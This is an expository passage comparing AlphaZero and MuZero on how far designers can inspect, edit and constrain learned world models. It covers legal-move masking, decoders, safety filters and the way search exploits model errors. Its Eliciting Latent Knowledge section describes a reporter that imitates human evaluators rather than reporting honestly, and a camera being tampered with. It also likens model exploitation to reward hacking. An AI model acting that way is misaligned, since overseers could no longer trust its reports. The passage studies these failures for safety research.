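### Legal moves, illegal plans

AlphaZero's designers could guarantee that the search followed only legal lines without knowing anything about the network. MuZero's designers can guarantee legal moves only at the root of the search, because Schrittwieser and colleagues mask illegal moves only where the program can query the environment. If the mask fails there, the environment can still reject an illegal move.

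These safeguards keep illegal moves off the real board, but a legal move can still depend on an illegal plan. Suppose MuZero gives up a knight because its search includes a queen jumping over a pawn four moves later. The mask allows the knight sacrifice because it is legal. Since the mask applies only at the root of the search, it blocks the queen's jump only when the game reaches that position, after the knight has been lost.

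Both safeguards also need an environment that has a way to check which actions are allowed. A chess server can reject an illegal move, but a kitchen has no list of permitted movements and cannot reject a robot's arm swing before the arm hits a shelf.

### Reading a line

A programmer can print any node of AlphaZero's search tree as a board, but a node in MuZero's chess tree is a hidden state of 16,384 numbers whose meanings no designer assigned. The branches are still readable, because each one is a move from a list the designers supplied. Anyone with a chess program can therefore replay MuZero's line and see the actual positions it would lead to.

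Replaying a line from MuZero's search on a real board does not show what the model predicted. If the hidden state no longer represents a bishop after six moves, the replayed board still shows the bishop, and MuZero's value for the position may look inexplicable. Outside games, there is often no program that can replay the line.

### Changing one rule of chess

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, tested nine changes to the rules of chess. One variant bans castling, another counts stalemate as a win, and a third, "torpedo" chess, lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board. Games could go on forever if pawns could move backwards or sideways, so the researchers also changed how those moves count under the fifty-move rule.

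Researchers edited the rules by hand and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant, for a million steps with the same settings. Every position in the search was legal under the new rules from the first game, when the network was still untrained.

To ban castling with MuZero, designers would make the same edit to the environment that enforces the rules. The legal-move mask would immediately remove castling at the root of the search. But the trained model would not change, so the search could still include lines that clear the squares beside the king and castle three moves later. The designers would have to discard the stored games in which players castled, up to a million of them, then generate new games and retrain the network.

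Even then, the training would only make the search unlikely to try castling. It would never correct the model's prediction of what castling does, because the mask keeps the move out of every new game. Torpedo chess would be easier in this respect, because the new pawn moves would appear in the games and the dynamics function could learn their results.

The retraining could also disturb what MuZero has learned about other rules, because it uses the same parameters for all its predictions. A chess engine keeps castling and pawn moves in separate code. After changing one rule in MuZero, a careful designer would have to retest the others.

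### How quickly does MuZero adapt?

The closest measurement comes from a much smaller task, Mountain Car. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues gave the task two end points, the top of the hill with a reward of 4 and the bottom with a reward of 2. Once MuZero had learned to reach the top, they cut the reward there to 1 and let MuZero practise only near the top. They then let it train everywhere and measured how long it took to start heading for the bottom.

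A planner with a correct model needs no extra practice, because it can immediately work out that the bottom is now the better goal. MuZero's best version lost the equivalent of 2,240 training steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method. MuZero's model helped, but it did not let the program apply the new reward everywhere at once. Only a reward had changed, not how the car moves.

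Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, suggest that MuZero adapts poorly partly because it updates its value estimates only for situations in its recorded games. Practice near the top therefore does not correct the estimates elsewhere. In a test with a simulated robot arm, two other programs with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. AlphaZero's value network would also be out of date after an edit to the engine, but its search would at least apply the new rule in every line.

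Physical systems can take longer to adapt to. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a program with a learned model needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in the dynamics of a real scale-model car, and about 40,000 to adapt from a simulated car to the real one.

A designer can build a program that detects such changes. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors its prediction error and drops old data when the dynamics shift. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding only the records from the part of the environment that changed. These methods help a model adapt to a change after it has happened, but they do not let a designer write the new rule into the model.

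It can be especially hard to learn from experience that a rule has disappeared. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tests agents on business software with 25 hidden rules. One change to the software switches off the rule that recalculates an item's total from its quantity and unit cost. The software doesn't announce the change, so an agent that learns only from experience has to notice that the total is no longer being recalculated.

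Readable rules can remove the need for new experience. In a test from *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), an AI system receives a working control program, the environment's source code and a description of a changed setting, and must revise the program without running the environment. According to *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), programs such as DreamerV3 learn a model from between 10,000 and 100 million interactions per game.

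### Testing the model and tracing a mistake

A programmer can test a chess engine without any player by counting legal sequences of moves. From the starting position, there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. An engine that gives any other total contains a mistake.

Designers cannot check MuZero's model by counting positions, but they can compare its predicted rewards and values with real results, or measure how much probability it gives to illegal moves. The results depend on which moves are tested. Because He and colleagues found larger errors for unlikely actions, a good result on the program's own games is weak evidence about other kinds of play.

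MuZero's parts are also hard to separate. AlphaZero's game engine works with any network, but MuZero trains its three functions together, so the prediction function from one training run generally does not work on hidden states from another.

Mistakes are harder to trace in MuZero than in AlphaZero. When AlphaZero plays a bad move, the positions in its tree are correct, so the fault lies in the network's evaluations or in too short a search. In MuZero, the dynamics function may also be at fault. Suppose the search gives a value of 0.8 to a lost position. The dynamics function may have produced a misleading hidden state, or the prediction function may have misjudged an accurate one.

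To find the source of a mistaken value of 0.8, a designer can play the moves on a real board and give the resulting position to the representation function. If the value drops to −0.9, the error probably arose during unrolling. If it stays at 0.8, the network misjudges the real position as well. The check is imperfect because, as de Vries and colleagues found, unrolling the model and encoding the real position can produce very different hidden states for the same moment. It also requires a rules engine or a real system on which the designer can safely try the moves.

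Hamrick and colleagues ran a broader version of this check by putting the real simulator into MuZero's search. Their experiment measures how much the model's errors reduce performance on average, but does not explain a particular move.

In robots, an error can pass through several parts of the system before it does harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in the controls leaves too little time to stop. A record of the final action alone would not show where the error began.

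### What a decoder shows

A decoder restores some of the ability to read a line of play, with little loss of playing strength. Guei and colleagues trained Go and Gomoku programs that were even slightly stronger with a decoder, by 89 and 49 Elo points respectively.

However, a decoder shows what a second network can extract from a hidden state, which may not be what the search uses. The search uses the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities, none of which pass through the decoder. In the corridor example, a decoder could draw the vase perfectly even if the numbers that recorded it had no effect on the prediction function's output. A designer who saw the vase in the picture might wrongly conclude that it had affected the plan.

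The search may also use information that the decoder misses. Guei and colleagues' Breakout program scored well even though its decoder left out the ball. Scoring well would be hard without information about the ball's position, so the hidden state probably recorded the ball in some form that the decoder had not learned to reconstruct.

Decoders are also less reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a designer may most need them. On positions from early in training, Guei and colleagues' decoder drew blurry stones where there were none, and it left out bricks in Breakout and the ball in Pong. A designer who sees a bad picture cannot tell from it whether the hidden state or the decoder is wrong.

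To find out what the search relies on, a researcher has to intervene. They could alter the part of the hidden state that the decoder uses to produce the vase, run the search again and see whether it chooses a different action. If the action stays the same, the vase in the picture probably played no part in the decision.

### Hidden states organized by object

Another approach is to give the hidden state a readable structure from the start. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) does this with COMET, a MuZero-style program. Before COMET starts learning its task, a separate network learns to divide images into "slots", ideally one for each object and one for the background. The researchers then freeze that network.

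COMET's model predicts what each slot will contain after an action, and training compares the prediction with the slots from the real next image. Unlike MuZero's hidden states, the slots therefore have a fixed reference outside the model. COMET also gives each slot a score between 0 and 1 that controls how much the slot influences the predicted policy and value.

Vakhitov and colleagues tested COMET on eight tasks, including finding a target among other shapes and lifting a block with a robot arm. Early in training, it scored higher on average than the programs they compared it with. It did best on two tasks that involve comparing objects, roughly matched the other programs on two others, and did not beat them at lifting the block. The researchers suspect the slots caused the lifting result, because they sometimes merged the block with the background.

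When the slots work, a designer can see which object the model is tracking and how much weight it gets, but the contents of a slot are still unlabelled numbers. Vakhitov and colleagues caution that their "causality scores" are learned measures of relevance, not independently identified causal effects. Their main results concern COMET's performance and leave open whether a person could use the slots to predict or correct its choices. Merged slots are especially hard to inspect because they hide the object the robot has to move.

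### Questions and goals for a learned model

With a rules engine, a designer can check whether the queen is still on the board with one line of code, and can use the same line to reward the program for keeping her. MuZero's hidden state has no entry for the queen. A designer could train another network to detect the queen from the hidden state, but would then have to check whether its answers are accurate.

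*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the AI safety organization Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imagined "SmartVault" that protects a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and a search looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos might look good only because someone has tampered with the camera. The network would have to account for the tampering to predict such a video, but people watching the video would not see that any tampering had occurred.

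An obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions from the predictor's internal numbers. People supply the correct answers in simple cases. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would answer after seeing the video.

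They give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly, but differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the owner needs the reporter.

Translation is simple if the predictor's concepts match ours closely. For example, if it records what is at every point in space, the reporter can look up where the diamond is. But the predictor may use concepts that don't correspond to "diamond" or "room" in any simple way, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch.

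Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the simpler reporter, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But a translator has to become more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, and could eventually be the more complicated of the two. These deliberately worst-case arguments show that a training method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about finding better methods.

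"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault owner who has a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show, and who trains a second model, the reporter, to tell from the first model's internal state whether the diamond is still there. MuZero's designers have less to work with, because MuZero does not predict video. Its hidden state may also omit the diamond if no reward depended on it, and then no reporter could recover the answer from that state.

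Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one most probable under the system's own model. A training method that depends only on the system's behavior cannot guarantee an honest system if human evaluators' feedback is always correct during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, because the method may produce a system that imitates the evaluators. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluators.

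The proof does not rule out methods that examine the inside of a network as well as its answers. It also assumes that the developers and the system use the same variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch. A designer working with MuZero's hidden states would have to solve that problem too.

### How much control was there to lose?

AlphaZero's designers could read the positions in its search tree, but they had less control than this suggests. They could not read the network's reasons for preferring one line of play to another. Tomašev and colleagues knew the exact rules of their chess variants and still found it hard to predict how those rules would affect play. Banning castling might lead to more attacks, because kings are more exposed, or to fewer, because the attacker's king is exposed too. The researchers had no established standard for judging how well AlphaZero played the variants,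 so they asked the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, to assess its play.

The researchers discovered the effects of changing the rules of chess by having AlphaZero play thousands of games. With a minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess, 51.3% without castling and 54.0% in torpedo chess. Editing the engine let the researchers set exactly which moves were allowed, but not how AlphaZero would use them.

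Rules also limit a program's moves without setting its aims. The rules of chess, for example, allow bad moves as well as good ones. A perfect rules engine for a house could predict that a vase will break, but it would not give a robot any reason to avoid breaking it. That reason has to come from the score, which MuZero's designers can still set in the environment. Exact rules do not guarantee sound judgement either, since people have beaten strong Go programs that searched with them.

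A hand-written model can also look authoritative when it is wrong. An out-of-date simulator of a cooling plant will still return a precise temperature, and people may trust that number more than a blurry picture from a decoder, even if the number is less accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid. This is an advantage over a learned model only if somebody checks those assumptions.

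The problem of eliciting knowledge also arises without a learned model of the environment. Christiano and colleagues note that it applies to the learned values and policies that guide a tree search, both of which AlphaZero had, and that it applies almost unchanged to model-free agents.

These arguments are convincing against the idea that AlphaZero was under its designers' control and MuZero is not, but designers could still check more in AlphaZero. Its network could misjudge a position, but the designers always knew which position it was judging. They could check whether that position was legal and whether the queen was still on the board, or change a rule and see the new result. In MuZero, the same training produces both the judgement and the state being judged, so designers have no independent description of the state to check the judgement against.

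For a task that never had a rules engine, the fairer comparison is with a model-free program, which turns observations directly into actions and has no plan to inspect. MuZero at least provides a list of planned actions and their predicted rewards, which designers can compare with what actually happens.

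## Can forbidden outcomes be kept out of a learned model's plans?

With AlphaZero, a designer could forbid an outcome by having the search test each new position and cut the branch if the test finds that outcome. A test for "White has no queen" would remove every line in which White loses the queen, at any depth.

MuZero's designers can still mask an action at the root, but many outcomes people want to forbid, such as a collision or a burnt pan, are not single actions. Designers have to train a classifier to recognize these outcomes in a hidden state, using examples labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier can make mistakes, and collecting unsafe examples may require causing accidents.

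The hidden state may also lack information the classifier needs, as with the vase in the corridor. Most experiments on this problem come from robotics. They use models that predict hidden states, as MuZero's does, but plan without its tree search.

### A block missing from the hidden state

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested what information a model's hidden state keeps. A planner steered a ball through a simulated maze with one block placed at random. The model received the ball's position and speed, along with camera images that showed the block. A program called a safety filter checked each proposed action and could override it by braking the ball.

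The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The model's encoder, the counterpart of MuZero's representation function, gave both scenes in each pair nearly the same hidden state. No filter that reads only this hidden state could reliably tell the two scenes apart.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the safety labels. They set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded episodes, sorted these actions by the filter's danger score, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. The filter accepts actions that score below the threshold. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the filter has at most a 2% chance of wrongly accepting it.

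| Use of the safety labels | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the existing hidden state | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Added to the model's own training | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder, trained on the labels alone | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall. The filter that could not detect the block still met this target because it detected enough of the other hazards, such as collisions with walls. A filter can therefore meet a guarantee about all hazards together while failing much more often on one of them.

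Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6% and 1%. The experiment covers one maze and one world model. The 2% guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, not to actions a planner chooses.

### A limit on predicted cost

One remedy is to have the model predict a cost as well as a reward. Designers assign a cost of 1, say, to each forbidden event in the training data, and the model learns to predict it from the hidden state and the action. The program then looks for behaviour that solves

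```
maximize  E[ sum of rewards ]    subject to    E[ sum of costs ] ≤ d
```

where d is the limit. SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to the Dreamer family of world models. One version samples sequences of actions, sets aside those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and picks from the rest by predicted reward. If too few sequences meet the limit, it favours those with the lowest cost.

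Another method trains a policy to maximize reward − λ × (cost − d), where d is the cost limit. The penalty weight λ rises while the cost is above d and falls while it is below. *PIGDreamer* (2025) uses a refined form of this penalty with 15 imagined steps and estimates the long-run cost with a separate network. Its training also uses information that the finished agent will not have.

Even if the model is accurate and training succeeds, the limit d applies only to the average cost per episode. If breaking a vase has a cost of 1 and d = 0.1, a robot may break a vase in one episode out of ten. Setting d to zero rules this out, but the planner can still accept a dangerous plan if the model wrongly predicts that it has zero cost. The policy also has to learn to respect the limit, whereas a rules engine removes forbidden moves from the search from the first game.

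Training the model to predict costs makes its loss depend on hazards, which favors recording them. In the maze, however, adding safety labels to the training barely helped the model record the block.

Labels for forbidden outcomes can be hard to get. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) infer what is forbidden from safe demonstrations. Their method varies an expert's actions inside a learned model. If a variation earns more reward than the expert did, they treat it as probably forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have chosen it.

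On five simulated robot tasks, this reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also used unsafe data. A four-legged robot, for example, broke the rule in 15.3 of every 1,000 time steps, compared with 82.3 under the earlier method. The inference is strictly valid only if the expert plays optimally and the learned model is accurate for the variations.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

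A cup that has slipped off a table is not yet broken, but no action can save it. Many safety filters therefore calculate from which hidden states the robot can still avoid failure, a method called reachability analysis. It starts with a classifier ℓ that gives a hidden state z a negative score if a failure has occurred. The filter then learns a safety value V:

```
V(z)  =  min{ ℓ(z),  max over actions a of V(z') }
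```

Here z' is the hidden state that the model predicts after action a. Suppose ℓ is 1 for an unbroken cup and −1 for a broken one. Once the cup has slipped, it will break whatever the robot does, so a falling cup also has a value of −1. A cup at the edge of the table has a value of 1, because the robot can still pull it back.

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the set of states with negative values the backward reachable set. When the robot proposes an action, the filter checks the value of the predicted next state. If that value is too low, the filter uses the action with the highest safety value instead.

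Abrupt switching between the two can interrupt the robot's task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) developed a filter that corrects actions smoothly, and it doubled the rate of completed tasks. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is running, which restores some of the ability to change a rule without retraining.

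With an exact model, a complete description of the state and a correctly calculated V, a robot that starts in a safe state can stay safe indefinitely. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, proved what remains of this guarantee for a related type of filter when the hidden state leaves information out:

```
true safety  ≥  −( Lγ/α + D )
```

A negative number on the left means the robot is in an unsafe state. The first term, Lγ/α, covers errors in the model. Here γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the hidden state, L is how steeply the filter's score can change, and α is a rate set in the filter. D is how far true safety can drop between real states that share a hidden state. If Lγ/α is 0.2 and D is 0.5, the designer has to build a margin of 0.7 into the filter and check that the filter can still enforce it. Calculating D requires the true states,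 which a robot with only a camera does not have.

Sometimes D is infinite. Suppose the hidden state records a pan's position but not its temperature, and any excess heat doubles every second. A pan with no excess heat stays safe, while one that starts 0.1 degrees too hot is about 102 degrees too hot after ten seconds. If both pans stay still, their hidden states are identical, and the model predicts them perfectly. Mootz and colleagues proved for a system of this kind that no program can detect the danger from the hidden states and actions alone, so the only remedy is to change what the encoder keeps.

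### Hazards that a camera cannot show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied this problem with a real robot arm. In what the paper calls an "estimation gap", the observations do not show whether the robot is already breaking the rule. In a "prediction gap", they show a failure once it happens but do not let the model predict it beforehand.

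In the test of the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. One model received ordinary camera images, and the other also received infrared images, which show temperature. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the camera-only filter left it on the hotplate in 85% of trials. The camera-only filter took control, but its fallback behaviour failed because it had not learned that lifting the pan would prevent overheating.

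In a related simulation, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but the damage showed on an ordinary camera only after the vehicle had left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where it overheated but the camera showed no damage.

Kim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes. For the wax, camera images removed 22% and infrared removed 80%. A classifier using the camera images was still right 87% of the time because most of the examples were safe, so ordinary accuracy hid much of the problem.

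They also propose using extra sensors only during training. They trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from camera images, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. It intervened at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared, and usually earlier, because the camera images did not show exactly when to lift the pan.

In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, and was not allowed to spill any. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model put the probability of one below 20%. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to recalibrate the filters, aiming to accept at most about 12% of movements that cause spills.

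| Movements allowed in 50 trials | Camera only | Camera and touch sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (should be stopped) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the other filter, but it also made it stop most harmless movements. The 12% figure is guaranteed only if future spills resemble the recorded ones. A rules engine that tracked the rice would allow every movement of the empty bottle and stop every spill.

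### Treating uncertainty as danger

A filter can also fail because a particular hazard was missing from the model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

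The UNISafe filter uses several networks trained to predict the next hidden state and measures how much their predictions disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a calibrated threshold, the filter treats the imagined state as a failure and steers away from it. The calibration guarantees that most familiar transitions will fall below the threshold, but not that unfamiliar ones will exceed it, because the researchers have no unfamiliar examples to calibrate with.

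In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how such a filter can miss an error. They let a simulated car drive into a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction, and UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted hidden state with the one encoded from the next real observation. It uses recent prediction errors to set the radius of a region around the next prediction, then judges the action by the lowest safety value in that region.

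They tested four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm, which replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled.

Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal say the method gives no formal guarantee of safety. It reacts only after an error appears, and the overheating pan would never trigger it, because the model predicts the hidden state perfectly.

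### Plans and proofs with an error margin

The planner in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) surrounds each predicted hidden state with a region large enough to cover the model's calibrated errors, and a learned safety classifier has to approve the whole region. In simulation, the planner moved a rope around an obstacle without touching it in all 35 trials, while a reachability filter did so in 37%. With a rule against lifting a cube too high, the rates were 94% for the planner and 0% for the filter. The paper's test on a real robot used a planner without safety constraints.

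Nath and colleagues prove that the hidden state stays inside the planned regions with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The proof assumes that errors during planning resemble the calibration errors and that the regions correctly account for them. For a 20-step plan to have 95% coverage, each step can have a failure probability of at most 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration examples. Even then, the plan is safe only if the classifier classifies the regions correctly.

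Formal checking is meant to give a stronger result. It groups the states of a learned model into finitely many abstract states. A program called a model checker then examines every possible course of events. Suppose the checker finds a 1% chance of collision within 20 steps, and the abstraction's probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points per step. The real chance is then at most 1% + 20 × 0.1% = 3%.

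It is hard to prove the error bound for every state the robot might enter. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot collects data and marking such routes as uncertified. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange also notes that existing methods for checking safety during learning either need an accurate model of the hazards or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

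### An exact cut in an inexact engine

Cutting a branch also prevents forbidden outcomes only to the extent that the engine matches the world. In chess the match is complete, but a hand-written kitchen simulator with no variable for temperature would never cut a plan that overheats the wax.

Carrying out a plan introduces further errors. In one experiment, Zhang, Chou and Chiu gave a planner the true map of the forbidden areas in four simulated mazes. The vehicle still spent up to 6% of its time steps inside those areas because the controller following the planned route cut corners.

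A simple cut also catches only forbidden states that the search reaches. If a car needs three seconds to stop and the search looks only two seconds ahead, the tree may contain no collision even though one is already unavoidable. A reachability filter is designed to catch this case, so even a learned one may offer protection that a simple cut does not.

Given these objections, an exact cut does not guarantee real-world safety, but it still has an advantage over the learned remedies. The designer of a kitchen simulator chose its variables and can see that temperature is missing, whereas a learned hidden state can omit temperature without anyone noticing. Kim and colleagues call such omissions from a learned state "unknown unknowns". For everything the engine does represent, the cut works in every case, including situations nobody has recorded.

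A designer using a learned model can still write an exact test for anything a sensor measures directly. Kim and colleagues, for example, labelled their training data by applying a fixed threshold to the infrared image. But a sensor measures only the present, and wax can keep melting after the robot lifts the pan. To act in time, the robot has to predict the temperature, and that prediction comes from the learned model.

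## Does search exploit the errors of its own model?

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. Researchers call the second case model exploitation.

Suppose 100 plans are all worth 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average, compared with about 11.5 for 10 plans and about 13.2 for 1,000. The estimates are right on average over all the plans, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and by more as the number of plans grows.

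So far the planner has lost nothing, because every plan was equally good. The next example adds a familiar plan worth 10, which the model estimates exactly. The unfamiliar plans are now worth only 8, and their estimates have the same random errors as before.

| Unfamiliar plans compared | Chance of picking one of them | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 90% | 8.2 |
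| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 8.0 |

A planner that never looked beyond the familiar plan would get 10 every time. In this example, more search makes the result worse.

### Reversed preferences

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let T be the true transition model, meaning the probabilities of each next state after each action, and let T′ be the learned one. J_T(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if the world follows T. The two models are exploitable for a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ with

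```
J_T(π) > J_T(π′)      and      J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)
```

So π is better in reality, but π′ is better according to the learned model. This definition depends only on the order of the policies, so a model that overrates every policy's value by 5 is harmless. A model with tiny errors may still swap the order of two policies of nearly equal value.

According to the main theorem, every imperfect model is exploitable if the set of policies is large enough, except models that give every policy the same value or rank all policies correctly. The set is large enough if it contains some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies whose probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's.

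The proof compares the directions in which a small change to a policy raises its value fastest under each of the two models. If these directions differ for some policy, a small step exists that raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies at the two ends of that step are a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two models must rank all policies alike, a case the theorem excludes. Restricting the planner to good policies does not rule out reversed pairs, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one.

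The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because the two policies may differ in value by only a millionth, and the proof does not imply that a planner would find them. The result is also compatible with value equivalence. A model that gives every policy its true value ranks them all correctly, however wrong its states are, so it is not exploitable.

The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small problem. The paper gives no general guarantee of safety for these sets either. It offers a counterexample with three policies, in which no imperfect model can be safe and also rank the policies differently from the truth. But every possible model in that example ranks the three policies correctly, so a planner choosing among them could not choose the wrong one.

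The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in reward while doing badly on the intended one. Their definition uses the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two models. The 2026 paper proves that for any exploitable model, some wrong reward function would produce the same reversed preference in the real environment. So even with exactly the right reward, an agent can behave as if the reward were wrong. The converse is false, since a wrong reward can mislead the agent in cases where no wrong model could, such as when rewards depend only on the action.

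### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Small reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if both differences in the definition are larger than ε. The paper then derives a safe horizon:

```
H  =  [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2
```

Here δ is the model's worst error for any state and action, measured as the share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states. If the horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most H, no reversal larger than ε is possible. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), so planning twice as far ahead requires a model with a quarter of the error.

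The formula assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1 that the planner knows exactly, and a discount factor below 1. Some problems reach the bound, but many do not come close. In one three-state example, the largest actual reversal was 0.66, while the formula could rule out only those above 8.79.

MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of about 333 steps. At that horizon, the formula would require δ to be below about 1 in 110,000 for a tolerance of ε = 1. Even if ε were a tenth of the highest possible total, δ would have to be below about 1 in 3,000. The condition is harder still to meet in deterministic games, because each prediction of a deterministic model is either entirely right or entirely wrong. One wrong transition anywhere makes δ equal to 1 and reduces the safe horizon to 1 + ε.

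Nobody can calculate δ for MuZero, because its hidden states do not correspond to real states. The formula is useful mainly for showing how quickly a worst-case guarantee disappears as plans get longer. Experiments are needed to find out how often planners actually exploit their models.

### A longer search and a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran that experiment on three publicly released world models that predict hidden states from images. The title refers to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make a network produce a wrong output. For instance, an image classifier can label a mosaic of coloured blocks a tabby cat with 99% confidence.

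Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 300 sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and keeps the 30 whose predicted end is closest to an image of the goal. This distance to the goal is the predicted cost. CEM then samples 300 new sequences around those 30, and repeats this 30 times. Researchers normally execute only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every iteration in the simulator, always from the same start.

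In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door into another room. With DINO-WM, the plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the true cost began to rise after iteration 11.

The researchers then counted the problems that a planner solved at an earlier iteration but failed with its final plan. They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, some of them with a second planner called MPPI. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that had been solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. The table shows a selection.

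| Task | Planner and model | Solved problems that the final plan lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) |
| Reacher (robot arm) | CEM with LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) |
| Cube (moving a cube) | CEM with LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | CEM with LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | None of 50 |

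Some of these losses are probably chance, since a problem counts as solved if any one of 30 plans happens to work. On Cube, the overall success rate fell only from 68% to 64%. The drop on Wall is too large to be chance. On all 61 Wall problems where the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

In another measurement on Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans at iteration 10 was also present in their true costs. By iteration 20, this had dropped to 44%. The rest of the difference was model error, so by then the planner was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of that error.

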